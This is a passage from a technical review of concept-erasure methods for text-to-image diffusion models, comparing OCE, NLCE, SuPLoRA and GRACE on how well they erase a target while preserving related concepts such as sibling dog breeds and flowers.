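where the $c_j$ are the concepts to preserve. These come in two groups. The general group consists of all the word embeddings in about 30,000 image captions, which OCE averages once and reuses for every erasure. The other group contains neighbours chosen for the particular target. The solution comes from a standard matrix decomposition:

$$M = W\Bigl(c^*c^\top + K_0 + \sum_{n} c_n c_n^\top\Bigr)W^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad P = UV^\top.$$

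Here $K_0$ is the average of $cc^\top$ over the captions, and the $c_n$ are the neighbours. The neighbours' terms are summed rather than averaged, so each listed neighbour counts about as much as all the captions together.

A rotation also limits the edit because, if the siblings stay where they are, the target must keep its old angle to each of them. In the right-angle geometry, if the siblings and their shared part stay fixed, the rotation can turn only the target's distinct part. Even reversing that part completely leaves a cosine of 0.6 between the target's old and new vectors. A rotation could turn one spaniel into another without moving the rest, but turning a spaniel into a truck would also move the other spaniels.

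When several concepts are erased together, matching each one to its own replacement creates conflicts. OCE therefore treats the targets as one space and the replacements as another, and pushes the target space away from directions outside the replacement space. It still preserves the kept concepts one by one. Sun and colleagues tested this combination on 100 celebrities. The erased people were still recognisable in 3.4% of images and the others in 94.4%, down from 97.5% before the edit. Also treating the kept concepts as a space gave 4.5% and 93.0%, and matching each target separately gave 7.6% and 91.4%. The edit took 4.3 seconds.

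The general captions ($K_0$) did little to preserve the other celebrities. Without $K_0$, OCE still kept 94.3% of these celebrities, although it erased less and changed images for ordinary captions more.

OCE removed everyday classes such as "cat" with almost no loss to the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, but this is an easy test of preservation. Sun and colleagues report that when the replacement is fine-grained, the output can fall between concepts instead of matching it. This could be a problem for dog breeds, because an image halfway between two spaniel breeds might count as either.

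### NLCE: putting the neighbours back

NLCE, the method of Shi and colleagues, suppresses the target concept, restores what is needed to generate neighbouring concepts, and then removes remaining traces of the target only from the part of the image where they appear.

NLCE finds the target's neighbours in a large pool of Wikipedia titles. It picks the titles whose text embeddings are closest to the target's, discards abstract or little-read ones, and ranks the rest by how similar their generated images look. The top ten become the list of neighbours, so the user doesn't have to write one.

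The edit then has three stages:

1. **Suppress and restore.** NLCE builds a matrix $P_T$ that picks out the part of a vector lying in the target's directions, and a matrix $P_N$ that does the same for the neighbours. Both give more weight to the directions that matter most. It multiplies the key and value matrices by
$$I - \beta P_T + \gamma P_N P_T.$$
The middle term removes the target's part, and the last term returns whatever portion of it the neighbours share.
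2. **Find the traces.** At each denoising step, the model runs once as a trial. NLCE looks for words that still point in the target's directions and records which areas of the image attend to them. It then weakens that attention in a second run.
3. **Clean up.** Where the attention exceeds a threshold, NLCE sets the image features to zero. It leaves the rest of the picture alone.

AdaVD and NLCE are the only direction-based methods here with published scores on fine-grained classes. The table compares them with GLoCE, the earlier adapter method that also edits only part of the image. All scores come from Shi and colleagues. Each pair gives the percentage of images that still show the target, then the percentage of other classes kept.

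| Erased | AdaVD | GLoCE | NLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 0 / 70.7 | 32 / 78.9 | 0 / 82.1 |
| Camellia | 60 / 69.9 | 92 / 78.6 | 12 / 84.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 0 / 60.7 | 84 / 74.5 | 16 / 79.1 |
| Bluetick | 0 / 60.8 | 28 / 73.6 | 0 / 75.9 |
| Ten flowers together | 42.4 / 69.3 | 80.0 / 79.2 | 24.4 / 91.8 |
| Ten dog breeds together | 34.4 / 60.0 | 78.0 / 78.3 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

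NLCE preserved more of the other classes than any other method in every row. For single targets, the test covered all the remaining breeds or flowers. Few of these can have been among NLCE's ten neighbours, so the results are better evidence about unlisted siblings than FADE's main scores. The target scores are rough because each single target has only 25 images.

The last two rows are puzzling because NLCE kept more dog breeds after erasing ten (91.9%) than after erasing one (79.1% or 75.9%). The likely reason is that NLCE works differently with several targets. It checks each prompt for the names of erased concepts, or for similar embeddings, and applies only the edits that match. A prompt for a poodle would then run through the unedited model. This would also explain why, when Shi and colleagues changed $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.2, the target's score changed each time but the score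 for the other breeds stayed at exactly 91.90%.

If that is right, the unedited model scores roughly 92% on these breeds, not the published 100%, and erasing a single breed with NLCE lowered the scores of the others by 13 to 16 points. The check on prompts protects siblings well as long as it distinguishes their names. But the prompt "a dog" could still produce an erased breed unless it also triggers the check.

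AdaVD's scores have a different problem. Like SPM, AdaVD kept about 60% of the other breeds whether it erased one or ten, and both methods scored 60.77% for the Bluetick. Two different edits are unlikely to do equal damage every time. A difference in how the images were generated could have lowered both methods' scores. If so, the table understates how well AdaVD preserves siblings.

The automatic lists vary in quality. For the Bluetick, NLCE found the Plott hound and the beagle, but also the cartoon dog Huckleberry Hound. For the Alpine sea holly, it found Flor de la Mar, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas. It still removed that flower completely and kept 82% of the others. It is unclear how much the list contributed, because SLD, a simpler method that steers each denoising step away from the target's name, also removed the flower completely and kept 81.6% of the others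 without any list. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would test this directly, but Shi and colleagues varied it only between 0.8 and 1.2 for breeds and flowers.

A bad list can also prevent erasure. For the breed called "Chow", NLCE chose names such as the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's and the television personality Chumlee, and the model still generated the breed. When the name was changed to "Chow (dog breed)", NLCE chose real dogs. Shi and colleagues say this failure raised the average rate at which erased breeds still appeared in the ten-breed test. But even if the Chow had appeared in all of its images, the other nine breeds would still have appeared in about 19% of theirs.

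The replacement may also be hard to distinguish from the target. After NLCE erased the Alpine sea holly, the pictures still looked much like that flower, although the classifier labelled them Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. As with sibling replacements, a low target score may then reflect only a small change in appearance.

### Erasing siblings as a group

Tu and colleagues point out that anyone with the code can switch off edits that run only during generation, such as those made by AdaVD and CARE. Their own method, SuPLoRA, changes the model's weights. To handle long lists of targets, it uses a language model to sort them into families and name a parent for each, such as "bird" for the jay, the macaw and the bald eagle. Each family shares one set of trainable weights.

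Training uses example images of the targets, and a separate model outlines each target with a mask. One loss reduces the attention between the target's name and the area inside the mask. Another applies the ordinary noise-prediction loss to everything outside the mask, to preserve the model's ability to draw the rest of a picture.

The protection for the parent comes from how SuPLoRA limits the change to each weight matrix. As in any LoRA, the edited matrix is $W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are small. SuPLoRA encodes several descriptions of the parent, finds the main directions in their embeddings, and chooses $B$ at right angles to them. It freezes $B$ and trains only $A$. For any embedding $h$ that lies in the parent's directions,

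$$(W + AB)h = Wh + A(Bh) = Wh,$$

because $Bh$ is zero. However training changes $A$, the layer responds to the parent as before.

The guarantee covers only the directions that SuPLoRA extracted from the descriptions. It also applies to each family's weights separately, but the last step merges all the families into one matrix by least squares, which only approximates the separate weights. This step uses ordinary captions and unrelated concepts to preserve other content.

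A sibling outside the erase list is not protected directly. If its embedding is the parent's embedding plus a distinct part, the parent's part is preserved, and the distinct part changes only as far as it overlaps the directions in $B$. Users don't have to list the siblings, but this protection depends on the embeddings having that structure.

Tu and colleagues tested SuPLoRA by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. They measured preservation on 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects:

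| Method | Erased celebrities (%) | Erased objects (%) | Other celebrities (%) | Other objects (%) | Parent's CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuPLoRA | 7.5 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 9.2 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| SPM | 10.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 |
| UCE | 9.9 | 7.8 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 24.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.3 |

SuPLoRA has the best balance, but the differences in the last column are hard to interpret on their own. Forget-Me-Not is a useful low reference point because its model scored 22.3 even though it often produced unusable noise. MACE's score is about 85% of the way from 22.3 to SuPLoRA's 26.1, and SPM's is almost equal to SuPLoRA's. The example images show a larger gap, because MACE and SPM could not produce coherent pictures of "person" or "bird" after 30 erasures in that family.

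In ablation tests, the method without any of its special components kept 60.5% of the other celebrities and objects on average. Adding the noise-prediction loss outside the mask raised this to 67.8%, adding the protected matrix $B$ raised it to 72.5%, and grouping the targets by parent raised it only to 72.9%. Grouping mainly saves space, cutting the trained weights from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes. Together, these components weakened erasure only slightly, raising the targets' average detection rate from 4.4% to 5.8%.

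The choice of $B$ matters less for the parent than the theory suggests. When Tu and colleagues trained both matrices as usual, the parent's CLIP score was 25.19. Freezing a random $B$ raised it to 26.08, and choosing $B$ at right angles to the parent raised it to 26.21. Most of the gain therefore came from freezing $B$, which gives the edit less freedom. For the other celebrities and objects, the choice of $B$ accounted for more of the gain, a little under half.

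SuPLoRA's test is fairer than some of the others because the kept celebrities and objects don't appear to have been used in training. But it doesn't separate an erased bird's siblings from unrelated objects, so losses among birds could be heavy despite the 65% for objects. Tu and colleagues also note that the method may work less well when the targets have little in common.

### GRACE: protection without a list

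*GRACE* protects other concepts without naming any neighbours. It collects the denoiser's internal features for many prompts about the target and finds the main directions in which they vary. Small adapters then learn to erase the target, with a penalty on any change outside those directions. During generation, each adapter switches on according to how much of the current feature vector $h$ lies in the target's directions:

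$$E = \frac{\|V^\top h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \text{gate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-40(E - \tau)}}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{K/C} + 0.03.$$

The columns of $V$ are the $K$ directions, and $C$ is the dimension of $h$. The square root is roughly the value of $E$ for a random vector, so the threshold is just above chance. If $E$ exceeds the threshold by 0.1, the gate is 98% open.

This should keep the adapters inactive for many unrelated pictures, but it is unlikely to protect a sibling concept. Two breeds with a cosine similarity of 0.8 overlap far more than chance, so a picture of either would open the gate. GRACE adds to the problem by subtracting the average feature vector before it finds its directions, which removes what all pictures of the target have in common. The remaining directions describe variation within those pictures, such as the contrast between a dog and its background, and pictures of other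 breeds vary in much the same way.

GRACE's main preservation result is an FID 52% lower than the average of five other methods. FID doesn't measure whether a sibling breed is still recognisable. Checking that would require a breed-by-breed test like the one Shi and colleagues ran.
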